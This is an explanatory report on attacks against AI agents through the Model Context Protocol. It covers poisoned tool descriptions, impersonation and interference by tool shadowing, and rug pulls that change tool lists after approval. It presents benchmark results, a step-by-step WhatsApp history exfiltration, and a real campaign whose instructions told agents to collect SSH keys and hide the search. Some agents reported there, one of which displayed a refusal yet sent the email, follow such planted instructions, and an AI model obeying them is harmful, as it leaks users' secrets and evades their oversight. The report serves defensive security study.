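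Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment cannot establish this because the clients did not all use the same model. For example, Cursor used several models under its default settings, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Their better evidence is that Claude Desktop and Claude Code got different ratings for reading files, although both used Sonnet 4.5.

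### Twelve frameworks and 18 models

A larger experiment separated the two factors. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios. Each model ran through 11 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations of model, scenario and setup.

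In each run, the agent had access to a harmless server with five tools for handling files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers' own server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. Unlike in MCPTox, the tools actually ran.

The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. This total combines outcomes of different severity:

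- In 255 runs, the secret reached the stand-in server.
- In 487 runs, a request reached that server without the secret.
- In 1,371 runs, the agent made a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the server.

The secret therefore demonstrably leaked in about 2.8% of the scored runs. A real attacker might succeed more often, because in 1,067 runs of the last group the agent called a tool on the malicious server. In this experiment the server only recorded the call, but a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

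None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Nine of the 12 set-ups, including the one without a framework, had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed as a side effect of how their software works. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which 14 of the scenarios used. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call. smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

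The differences between models were much larger. The table shows 10 of the 18.

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
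| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, whereas refusals had been rare in MCPTox a year earlier. But in four of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection (a malicious instruction placed in its input) and still made the call.

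The success rate also depended on where the instruction was placed and how it was written. In the 26 scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli class as ordinary tool poisoning, where the instruction is in the description, the attack succeeded in 27.2% of runs. Instructions in the annotations succeeded in 24.3%. An attack on how the model fills in parameters succeeded in 51.9%, but this was tested in only one scenario. Instructions written in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs. Instructions in Chinese or German worded as compliance rules succeeded in 66.0%, which suggests that some models' safety training is weaker outside English.

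### Why the rates differ

Part of the variation comes from the models themselves. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2 (43.7% compared with 21.6%). Neither size nor age reliably predicts resistance. The researchers think differences in safety training are the most plausible cause. They also warn that some models may have seen similar attacks during training, because the test scenarios are based on published techniques, and that these models might do worse against new attacks. The leading developers' most recent models don't seem to appear in any published test of this kind.

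The same model can also get very different results in different studies. DeepSeek-R1 had an attack success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment. The attack texts were different, and MCPTox did not require the agent to carry out the call. DeepSeek-R1 may also have looked resistant in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment because it had trouble using the tools. They did not measure how well the models completed their tasks without an attack.

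The harm that the attacker asks for probably matters as well. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested nine models on 25 kinds of attack, keeping the surrounding software the same. Poisoned descriptions that induced an unnecessary extra tool call succeeded in 51.9% of runs, and those that changed the user's parameters in 43.0%. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 80.0% and 66.7%, far above the 12.4% that Shaikh and Montaruli found for the same model. An extra call may seem harmless to a model that would refuse to send a secret to an unknown address. (COPEX also has a category called "tool poisoning", with a rate of 26.7%, but it covers faked validation results.)

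A looser definition of success produces higher success rates. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the malicious instruction becomes part of the agent's plan, even if the agent never carries it out. By that measure, nearly 100% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. The scoring method also affects the rate. Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks in two ways. The average success rate was 76.7% when a program checked the logs for specific events and 83.3% when a language model judged whether the attack had achieved its aim.

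The influence of the surrounding software is harder to determine. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study in which this software explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, which fits the similar averages of most frameworks. But for Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups. The clients that Huang and colleagues tested also do more than a framework, because they control which files the agent can open, which commands need approval and what standing instructions the model receives. Each of these can determine whether a poisoned description leads to harm.

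## Tool shadowing: imitating or interfering with a trusted tool

A poisoned tool can do harm by itself, but tool shadowing needs a trusted tool that the agent also uses. The term covers two attacks. In impersonation, a malicious server offers a tool whose name matches or resembles a trusted tool's, and the agent calls the impostor. In interference, the agent calls the genuine tool, but a description from the malicious server has changed how the agent uses it, so that it adds a recipient to an email, for example.

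Some papers, such as *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), use the term for both attacks. The distinction matters in practice because a client can prevent name collisions by renaming tools, but renaming doesn't prevent interference.

A user might connect a company's email server, which offers a tool called `send_email`, and then add a second server with a tool of the same name. If a call meant for the first server reaches the second, the second server's operator receives the recipient's address and the whole message. The operator can forward the message and report success, so the user may never notice.

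### How clients resolve duplicate names

A client that lists the tools of all connected servers together needs a rule for tools with the same name. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients distinguish them, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each name. If two servers that the user has labelled `work` and `extras` both offer `send_email`, the model receives `work_send_email` and `extras_send_email`.

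The identifier has to come from somewhere other than the server. Each server reports its own name, but an impostor can report the trusted server's name. According to the specification, these names may not be unique, and clients should not rely on them to tell servers apart. A label from the user's configuration is safer because the server cannot choose it.

Clients and agent software have used at least four rules:

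| Rule | What happens when two servers offer `send_email` | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The model sees two different names | Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Zed |
| Reject | The software reports an error | OpenAI's Agents SDK |
| First match | The call goes to the tool that comes first | Cursor, in tests from 2025 |
| Last registered | The later tool replaces the earlier one | Gemini CLI, if both servers have the same label |

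Google's Gemini CLI adds a prefix to every MCP tool's name, whether or not there is a collision. According to its documentation, the full name consists of `mcp`, the server's label in the user's configuration and the tool's own name. The last-registered rule applies only if two servers have the same label and offer tools with the same name.

Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* reports that model providers' APIs reject requests containing two tools with the same name, which gives clients another reason to add prefixes. The code editor Zed had this problem until Fenner's *agent: Namespace MCP server tools* added a prefix. Zed's interface still showed the name supplied by the server, so a user could see two tools that looked the same. Cline's approval screen is more helpful because it shows the server's name and the tool's description, according to *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026).

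A prefix works only if the client also uses it when calling the tool. Cursor added prefixes in 2025, but Li and Gao found that it ignored them when making the call. Even when the model chose the second server's tool, Cursor ran the one that came first in its list, which followed the server order in the configuration file. Cursor may have changed this since.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a Cursor user reported that the servers for GitHub and Obsidian, a note-taking app, both offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. Calls meant for Obsidian went to GitHub's tool, which returned an error because a required argument was missing. The user noticed only because the two tools took different arguments, and an impostor that accepted the same arguments would have caused no error.

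Other software either stops when it finds a duplicate tool name or uses the tool from the server that connected first, according to *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026), a developer's blog post. Stopping is safer, but it lets any server disable a trusted tool by copying its name.

### How often agents choose an impostor

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested which features of an impostor tool lead a model to choose it. They connected an agent to one trusted server, whose only tool fetched and stored a dataset, and to one hostile server with a single tool. The hostile tool's name was either identical to the trusted tool's or unrelated to it. Its description was unrelated, copied, or similar in substance with added claims of authority, such as official verification. Its input schema either accepted the same arguments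 as the trusted tool or did not.

This gave 12 versions of the hostile tool. The researchers ran each version 50 times on each of five models, using 10 differently worded requests five times each. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent chose the hostile tool, for seven of the 12 versions.

| Name | Description | Arguments | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
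|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Unrelated | Different | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Same | Unrelated | Same | 0% | 28% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Same | Copied | Different | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same | Copied | Same | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Same | Claims authority | Same | 26% | 100% | 70% | 96% | 100% |
| Unrelated | Copied | Same | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated | Claims authority | Same | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

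Copying only the trusted tool's name almost never worked. The attack became reliable when the name, description and arguments all matched, and no model then chose the trusted tool in any of its 50 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use (94% of runs), which is much safer than guessing but helps only if the user can tell which server is genuine. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but the attack still succeeded in every run against three models.

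Those rates are surprisingly high, since a model choosing at random between two identical definitions would pick the impostor only about half the time. Something probably favoured the impostor, perhaps the order of the tools or the way the client labelled them. Anbiaee and colleagues did not vary the order separately. Their results are good evidence that impersonation can work, but the exact rates may not carry over to other clients or to tasks other than fetching a dataset.

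The last row of the table is the most troubling for prefixes, because the hostile tool had a completely different name. A prefix ensures that the call goes to the tool the model selected, but the model can still select the wrong one. In repeat tests with five unrelated names, DeepSeek V3 chose the hostile tool in an average of 69.6% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 46.0%, GPT-5.4 in 24.8% and Qwen3.7 Max in 20.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose it but asked the user in 22.4% of runs.

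An attacker can also offer several impostors at once, though this does not always help. When the name and arguments matched but the description was unrelated, going from one hostile tool to 10 raised the rate for Qwen3.7 Max from 40% to 100% but lowered it for DeepSeek V3 from 28% to zero.

A similar name can be enough to start a longer attack. In an example from *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a malicious tool copies the name of a tool for looking up medical articles and adds `_v1`. When the agent calls the malicious tool, it returns a false error message containing instructions. The agent follows them, reads personal information and writes a phone number to a location the attacker specified.

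### The WhatsApp demonstration

A malicious server can interfere with a trusted tool even if the agent never calls the malicious server. Invariant Labs first demonstrated this in April 2025 with another version of its addition tool. Its description included the claim that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a particular address. Cursor's agent then used a trusted server to send the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had specified another recipient.

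A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined interference with a rug pull to steal a user's message history:

1. The user connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server whose only visible purpose was to provide a random fact of the day.
2. The user approved the fact tool, whose description was harmless at that point.
3. The malicious server changed the description the second time it was launched. The client did not alert the user.
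4. The new description contained a rule for WhatsApp's `send_message` tool. It told the model to send messages to the attacker's number, supposedly a proxy that would pass them on, and to include the results of any earlier request for the user's chats.
5. The user asked the agent to send a message. The agent had already listed the user's chats, so their contents were in the conversation.
6. The agent called the genuine `send_message` tool with the attacker's number, the user's short greeting and the chat history.
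7. Cursor asked the user to confirm. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", with the history out of sight to the right.
8. The user confirmed, and WhatsApp delivered the history to the attacker.

The user could have stopped the attack at step 7, but people who rely on their contact list may not recognise a raw phone number. The interface also hid the scrollbar, so nothing indicated that the message continued.

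### Why the logs look normal

The request that the WhatsApp server received in step 6 looked ordinary. It came from the user's own client, used the user's account and contained a valid number and some text. The server could not compare the call with what the user had asked for, because the conversation stays with the client. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the message from the attacker, who was its recipient.

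The malicious server's log would contain no tool calls, only requests for its list of tools. The agent's visible history would show only the trusted tool. Invariant Labs note that running the malicious server in a sandbox would not help, because its code does nothing harmful. The attacker could activate the malicious description briefly, or only for certain users, then restore the harmless version.

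To reconstruct such an attack, an investigator would need the full arguments of the WhatsApp call and a copy of the tool definitions the model had received by then. A log that records only tool names and whether each call succeeded would omit both.

### How often agents follow cross-server instructions

Li and Gao tried the email attack on four clients with up to three models each, five times per combination. It worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and sometimes displayed a refusal but sent the email anyway. All the clients except Cline hid call details by default, so the user saw only that an email had been sent. Five runs per combination are enough to show that the attack can work but too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

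*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports a larger test of 10 models with publicly available weights. In each of 24 cases, the model received two tools that looked harmless, and the description of one contained an instruction about using the other. In one case, the description of a supposed compliance tool instructed the model to send an outside address a copy of every file it wrote. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool with the arguments the attacker wanted.

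The attacks succeeded in 387 of 719 scored runs, or 53.8%. The rate ranged from 36.1% for Qwen3 Next 80B to 79.2% for Qwen3 235B. In the control runs, which had the same tools but no malicious instruction, no model made the attacker's call. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, it succeeded in 74.4% of runs. The models therefore followed the instruction nearly three-quarters as often when it came from a tool's publisher as when it came from the user.

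These figures come from 24 cases. Each was run three times, but at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so the repeats add limited information. The tools were also simulated, without real servers. Still, the average is not far from MCPTox's result for descriptions that change the arguments of a legitimate call. Neither Syed and Yasaei nor Li and Gao tested the leading closed models of 2026.

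Where an instruction appears seems to matter a great deal. Invariant Labs also attacked the WhatsApp agent without a malicious server, by sending the user a message containing instructions, which worked but was harder. In Syed and Yasaei's experiments, ordinary poisoned descriptions succeeded in 53.3% of runs on models trained specifically for agent work, while instructions in tool results succeeded in 6.7%. The two sets of cases differed in number and style, so location may not explain the whole gap.

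### Why prefixes do not stop interference

The client uses prefixes to determine where to send a call. In the WhatsApp attack, the call went to the right server under the right name, and only its arguments were wrong. Both of Invariant Labs' malicious descriptions referred to the trusted tool with a prefix. Clear names can therefore help an attacker specify which tool the model should misuse.

Blocking the malicious server's tools does not necessarily help. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares a mathematical model of the email attack with a reference run in which the user's email goes only to the intended recipient. Under attack, the attacker's inbox receives mail that depends on the user's private message, so the system is insecure by this definition. Withdrawing permissions only from the server that supplied the description does not change the result, because the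 harmful call uses the trusted mail server. The model treats this call as a separate email, whereas the real attack alters the one the user wanted to send.

Since the weakness lies in the shared context, a more direct remedy would be to give each server its own.

### Separate contexts for separate servers

A client could run a separate conversation with a model for each server. A coordinating model would talk to the user, give each conversation a subtask and collect the results. The conversation that handled WhatsApp would never contain the description of the fact tool, so the rule about `send_message` could not reach it. *MCP-38* recommends isolating contexts in the client as a remedy for prompt injection in general.

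The experiments above do not measure the drawbacks of this design, but several follow from it. An agent that can now read a file and email a summary in one conversation would need three, which means more calls to the model and longer waits. Shorter tool lists would offset some of the added expense. Each conversation would also contain only the information the coordinator had passed on. If the user had said earlier that a client's name was confidential, that instruction might not reach the model writing the email.

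The coordinator also has to decide which server should handle each subtask. If it relies on the servers' own descriptions, a malicious publisher can influence it directly. Preventing it from calling the servers' tools would reduce the danger but not eliminate it. When Syed and Yasaei presented poisoned descriptions as catalogue text for tools the model could not call, the attacks still succeeded in about a quarter of runs. The user or the client's developer would therefore have to write the summaries the coordinator reads, which is a lot of work in an ecosystem with thousands of servers.

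Results must also pass from one conversation to another, and they can contain malicious instructions. The client could accept only fixed formats, such as a date or a number, but this would rule out many useful tasks, including summarising a document. Separating the conversations would not stop impersonation either, because the coordinator could still choose the wrong server.

Users can get part of the benefit with less effort by connecting only the servers they need for a task. Gemini CLI, for example, lets them list the servers it may connect to and exclude individual tools. Someone who wants a random fact of the day can ask for it in a session that has no access to WhatsApp.

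## How a tool list gains new capabilities after approval

Connecting only the servers needed for a task limits the tools an agent starts with, but those servers can still add, remove or rewrite tools while the agent is working. MCP has a standard way to do this, which publishers have good reasons to use but can also use for a rug pull.

### How a change reaches the model

A server that can announce changes to its tools sets a flag called `listChanged`. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, the client must ask for these announcements by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request that specifies the kinds of change it wants to know about. The request opens a long-lived stream of messages. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server first confirms which of these kinds it supports and must not announce any that the client has not requested.

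When the server later gains a tool, it sends the client this message, shown without the bookkeeping fields:

```json
{
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"
}
```

The message does not identify the tool or describe the change, so the client sends `tools/list` again and the server returns its complete current list. The client can then include the new definitions the next time it calls the model. An agent may call its model dozens of times during one task, usually after each tool result, so a new definition can influence the agent's next action even if the user has made no new request.

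A change can also reach the model without a notification. Servers "should" send one but do not have to, and clients fetch the list again for other reasons, such as a restart or the expiry of a stored copy. A publisher who wants to avoid attention can skip the notification and return different definitions the next time the client fetches the list.

### Why honest publishers change their tools

The most ordinary reason a tool list grows after approval is that a new version of the server does more than the old one. Other servers add tools once they have information about the user or the user's project. A reply to *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, gives two examples. One server offers only a login tool until the user signs in, then adds tools for that user's account. Another detects the type of software project that is open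 and adds tools to suit it. *Tool resynchronization*, part of the documentation for the online-shop platform BigCommerce, recommends fetching the tool list again after a reconnection or a change in login status.

Another reason is cost, since every definition takes up space in the model's input and makes each step more expensive. The forum request describes a small server that starts with a single tool for discovering others and adds the full set only when the agent needs it.

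Clients have handled these changes inconsistently. Zed reloads a server's tools when it receives the notification, according to Sørnes and Zubiaga's *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. Cursor's command-line client ignored the notification, according to the forum request. The user tested the client with a server that added a second tool, `hello_world`, after the agent called the first. The new tool became available only after the user restarted the session, and Claude Code behaved the same way.

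*MCP dynamic tools not always available in Responses API* describes a developer's test in which OpenAI's programming interface only partly handled a change to the tool list. The developer asked for a greeting and then a calculation, and the calculation tool appeared only after the agent called the greeting tool. OpenAI's system fetched the longer list, but the new tool apparently did not reach the model in time to be used. Any of these clients may have changed since.

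Ignoring notifications offers little protection, because the client loads the changed list the next time it starts. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the random-fact tool's description changed on the second launch, so the attack did not depend on a notification.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The previous revision of MCP, dated 25 November 2025, put few limits on how a tool list could change. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that starts with a tool called `connect_database` and adds `query` and `list_tables` to its list after the agent calls that tool.

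Alexander's proposal, which became part of the July 2026 revision, put an end to this. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the protocol | Yes | No |
| List differs between connections | Allowed | Forbidden |
| List changes as a side effect of another request | Allowed | Forbidden |
| List changes over time | Allowed | Allowed |
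| List differs with the user's authorization | No specific rule | Allowed |
| Notification of changes | Server should send it if it declared support | Same, but only to clients that have subscribed |
| Time for which clients may reuse the list | Not stated | Server must state it |

The motive was practical, since the November revision did not specify when a session began or ended and clients handled this differently. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one open until the application closed. A server could not determine how long tools it added partway through a session would last.

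Tool lists that might depend on the session were also difficult to reuse. An agent that starts 20 helper agents, each connected to the same five servers, generates 100 requests if every helper has to fetch every list for itself. When the lists do not depend on the session, the main agent can fetch the five lists once and share them. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, adds that removing sessions lets any machine in a server's data centre handle any request, which makes large services easier to run.

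Alexander expected few servers to need major changes. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90.0% did not use the session identifier in their own code, and 2.5% used it to store information between calls. The survey did not measure how many servers changed their tool lists during a session.

Under the new rules, the database server has to list `query` and `list_tables` from the start. `connect_database` returns a connection identifier, which the model passes to the other two tools, and they return an error without it. This also helps security because a user who inspects the list before the agent starts work can see everything the server offers at that time.

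The revision still allows a tool list to change for other reasons. Alexander mentions new server versions and changes to a user's subscription plan or granted permissions. Tools can therefore still appear in the middle of a task. For example, if the user grants an agent wider access to an account, the server can respond to the next `tools/list` request with tools that use that access.

### Why the rules do not bind a malicious publisher

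A client cannot verify why a server returned a particular list of tools. If a new tool appears just after a call, the call may have triggered it, which the protocol forbids, or the publisher may have released an update at that moment, which the protocol allows. Two clients with the same permissions would have to compare their lists at the same time to catch a server that treats connections differently. Even then, a difference might come from an update that had reached only some of the publisher's machines.

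A publisher can also carry out a rug pull without breaking the rules about when a tool list may change. The rules allow a list to change over time, so the publisher can replace a harmless definition with a malicious one for every user at once. They also allow lists to differ by authorization, so the publisher can show the malicious definition only to customers with valuable accounts.

The older rules are still in use. A client that supports both revisions uses the old protocol with a server that has not moved to the new one. Most of the remote servers whose version Wang, Zhu and colleagues could observe in November 2026 had not yet moved.

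The new rules could still help defenders indirectly. As more legitimate servers follow them, it will become unusual for a tool list to change right after a tool call, and a client could treat such a change as a warning sign.

Attackers have already used this kind of trigger. Two weeks after the July revision came out, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a campaign that Pillar Security had discovered. It involved a server called productivity-suite, which had one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, added new instructions to its tool list. These told the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user. The server's ready-made prompts contained similar instructions.

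The delay was meant to defeat inspection. A reviewer who connected, read the definitions and tried each tool once would have seen only the harmless version. Pillar's researchers obtained the malicious version from the live server by sending ordinary text requests, and it matched the server's public source code.

The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects. One account submitted 23 in 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden Python file on the user's machine, and two were submissions to directories or lists. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 had been closed without being merged and four were still open. Fogel reports no victims.

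### How filehelper gains a delete tool

A change to a server's tool list can alter an agent's work without any hidden instructions. Suppose the installed program for the harmless filehelper server from earlier contains a third tool, which it leaves off its list until a time the publisher chooses. The user's client supports notifications and lets the agent use filehelper without asking about each call.

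| Time | Event | What the agent can do through filehelper |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The user approves `list_files` and `read_file` | List and read files |
| 9:01 | The client subscribes to changes in the tool list | List and read files |
| 9:10 | The user asks the agent to find old drafts in the project folder and tidy it up | List and read files |
| 9:11 | The agent lists the folder and starts reading | List and read files |
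| 9:12 | filehelper adds `delete_file` to its list and notifies the client | List and read files |
| 9:12 | The client fetches the list and gives the model three definitions | List, read and delete files |
| 9:13 | The agent deletes four files that it takes to be old drafts | List, read and delete files |

The new definition could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Delete one file. Use this to remove files the user no longer needs.",
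  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Path of the file to delete"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

Nothing in this text is false or suspicious. At 9:10, the agent could only have read the drafts and reported which looked old. Three minutes later, the same request to "tidy up" could reasonably include deleting them, and the model had no information showing that the user had approved filehelper as a tool for reading.

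The user might have noticed the change if the client had asked for permission at 9:13, but a setting like GitLab's blanket approval removes that prompt. The registry record would not show the change either. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that MCP does not require the client to ask for approval again.

### Five routes to a deleted file

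Adding a tool is the most visible way for filehelper to go from reading files to deleting them. The publisher has four others.

| Route | Example | Does filehelper's definition change? | Whose authority deletes the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | filehelper adds `delete_file` | Yes, the list gains an entry | filehelper's |
| Wider input schema | `read_file` gains an argument that makes it delete the file | Yes | filehelper's |
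| Rewritten description | `read_file` keeps its name and arguments but has new instructions for the model | Yes | The agent's, if it has another tool that can delete |
| Changed code | `read_file` deletes each file after returning its text | No | filehelper's |
| Steering another server | filehelper's description gets the agent to use a delete tool from a trusted server | Yes, unless the text was there from the start | The trusted server's |

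An approved tool can also gain a capability through a new argument in its input schema. This can be harder to notice than a new tool because the list still contains the same names. For example, `read_file` might gain an optional `after_reading` argument with the values `keep` and `delete`. If the user has told the client to always allow `read_file`, and the client stores that permission under the tool's name, the permission now covers deletion too. The user might see the new argument in an approval dialog, but only if the client still shows one.

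An added argument can also collect information, as the spare `sidenote` argument did in Invariant Labs' addition tool.

Filehelper's code still only reads files, so rewriting its description cannot delete anything by itself. To delete a file, the agent needs another tool, such as the command line built into many coding agents. Trail of Bits used that kind of access when its poisoned description led agents to change the permissions on a user's files.

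**Changed code** doesn't show up in a tool's definition, so a client can't notice it there. `read_file` keeps the same name, description and arguments, and still returns the text the agent asked for. *MCP-38* lists several ways this can happen. A publisher can put a backdoor in an update, move a remote server to another address, or make a series of small changes that each look harmless. The change can also come from a dependency, which is other people's software that the server relies on.

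Fixing the version of a server does not necessarily prevent this last case. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Corelight tested servers that were supposed to stay at a fixed version and found that they silently downloaded new dependencies. The code on the user's machine could therefore change even if the publisher of filehelper is honest and careful.

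**Steering another server's tool** is the interference form of tool shadowing. The user might have connected a trusted server for the company's shared drive and approved its delete tool months ago. A new description for filehelper's `read_file` could then falsely state that the agent must delete the shared copy of a file before opening the local one. filehelper would gain no capability. The agent could already delete files from the drive, and the new description would change only when it did so.

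### Whose authority does the damage

In the filehelper timeline, the delete tool is new to the agent but gives filehelper no new power. Filehelper runs as a local program without a sandbox, so a malicious version could have deleted the same files at 9:00. According to ITPro, a co-founder of the security company Koi said that users of postmark-mcp had run its code "with full permissions". Most local servers also run with full permissions.

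A malicious publisher might still want the agent to call `delete_file`, because the log would then show a deletion that seems to follow from the user's request. If filehelper deleted the same files by itself, an investigator who found no matching call would have reason to suspect the server.

The new tool makes more difference when the publisher is honest. An honest publisher's server would never delete files on its own, but the agent can now make it do so by mistake. Someone else could also exploit the tool, for instance by putting malicious instructions in a document that the agent reads. When the user approved filehelper, such instructions could not have made it delete anything.

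Remote servers are different because they depend on access tokens. A remote version of filehelper might run on its publisher's machines and work with files in the user's cloud storage. If its token permits deletion, the publisher can delete the files directly, even if the list has no delete tool. With a read-only token, a call to `delete_file` will fail, but a new tool could give the publisher a plausible reason to ask for more permissions. Jaiswal describes a feature in the July revision's release candidate that lets servers request additional permissions partway through a session, and a user who wants to tidy a folder may well grant them.

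A changed definition is most useful to an attacker who needs something the server cannot reach, such as an SSH key on the user's laptop or another server's access token. The agent may also have information that the server lacks, such as which of several contracts the user is about to sign, and an attacker can try to exploit that information by rewriting the tool's description.

Sandboxing makes local servers more like remote ones in this respect. If the sandbox prevents filehelper from writing to the disk, its own code cannot delete files, and a new `delete_file` tool would return an error. A rewritten tool description could still lead the agent to delete a file with a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

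### Which routes attackers have used

The clearest examples from real attacks involve changed code. Besides postmark-mcp, one example is the npm package `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, which let an agent run commands on the user's machine. Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* reports that versions from 1.0.6 onwards contained a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. Checkmarx reported the package to npm on 1 October 2025, and npm removed it.

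Koi's *MCP Malware Wave Continues* describes two backdoors in that package, neither of which needed the agent to call a tool. One ran during installation, so it affected even people who never started the server. The other ran whenever the server did, so it would still work if the user's security settings had blocked the installation script.

Other attackers have published servers that were already malicious when users installed them, so these were not rug pulls. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) reports on three packages, with about 1,600 downloads in total, that contained the same reverse shell. Their documentation openly stated that the server would connect to a particular address when it started, possibly to make the connection look like a normal feature. The fake cryptocurrency servers that ThreatRoundup and others described in late 2026 were also malicious when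 installed. Like the backdoored update, these attacks relied on the access that a local program has from the moment it starts.

Rewritten descriptions have a shorter history outside demonstrations. PolicyLayer (2026), a security vendor's reference page, found no confirmed rug pull with named victims as of April 2026. Deadbugz followed in August, with a live server and a real attempt to distribute it. Its instructions also covered other tools, so the attacker changed the server's own definitions and also tried to steer the agent's existing access. Deadbugz is evidence that attackers have adopted the technique, but not that it has worked for them. The successful examples of steering a trusted server after a rug pull, such as the WhatsApp attack, come from researchers.

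None of these attacks used new tools or wider schemas. Developers have shown with harmless tools such as `hello_world` that a new tool can appear during a session, at least in clients that respond to the notification. But when a malicious publisher adds tools or widens schemas, the agent mostly gains abilities that the server already has, which may be why attackers have preferred other methods.

Attackers also have reason to prefer malicious code to malicious descriptions, because a reverse shell runs the same way every time, whereas a description works only if the model follows it, and some recent models rarely do. But a remote server's code never runs on the user's machine, so attackers who publish one don't have that option. The Deadbugz attacker mostly promoted a remote server, which had no direct access to the SSH keys the attacker wanted, so an agent had to fetch them. Many servers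 in the official registry are available only remotely, so attackers who use the registry may come to depend more on changing what the model reads.

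## How often honest tools change

A client can detect a rewritten definition by comparing it with the one the user approved, but the comparison does not show why the publisher changed it. Honest publishers also change their tools, and the more often they do, the less usable a defence that reacts to every change becomes. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), an account of the company's automated checks on software updates, argues that a check that often fires without a real problem is worse than no check, because its owner learns to ignore it.

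### What can change

Any change to a tool over time, honest or malicious, is called drift. There are four kinds, and each can happen without the others.

| Kind of drift | Example with filehelper | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry record | The publisher rewrites the server's one-line description | Compare copies of the registry from different dates |
| Package version | npm offers version 1.1.0 as well as 1.0.0 | Read the package's release history |
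| Live definition | `read_file` gains an argument | Run or contact the server and request its tool list |
| Behaviour | `read_file` starts deleting the files it reads | Call the tool and compare the results |

Registry records and release histories are public, so researchers can study them for thousands of servers, but neither includes the tool definitions that the model reads.

### Registry records

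In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 states of the official MCP Registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Over those 89 days, the registry grew from 3,510 active servers to 18,966. Bharti checked whether any part of a server's record had changed, and separately whether its registry description, a one-line summary of at most 100 characters, had changed.

| Period | Servers with any change to the record | Servers with a changed description |
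|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.87% | 3.32% |
| 60 days | 16.30% | 5.52% |
| 89 days | 19.11% | 6.85% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable, because only servers listed early in the study could be followed for 89 days.

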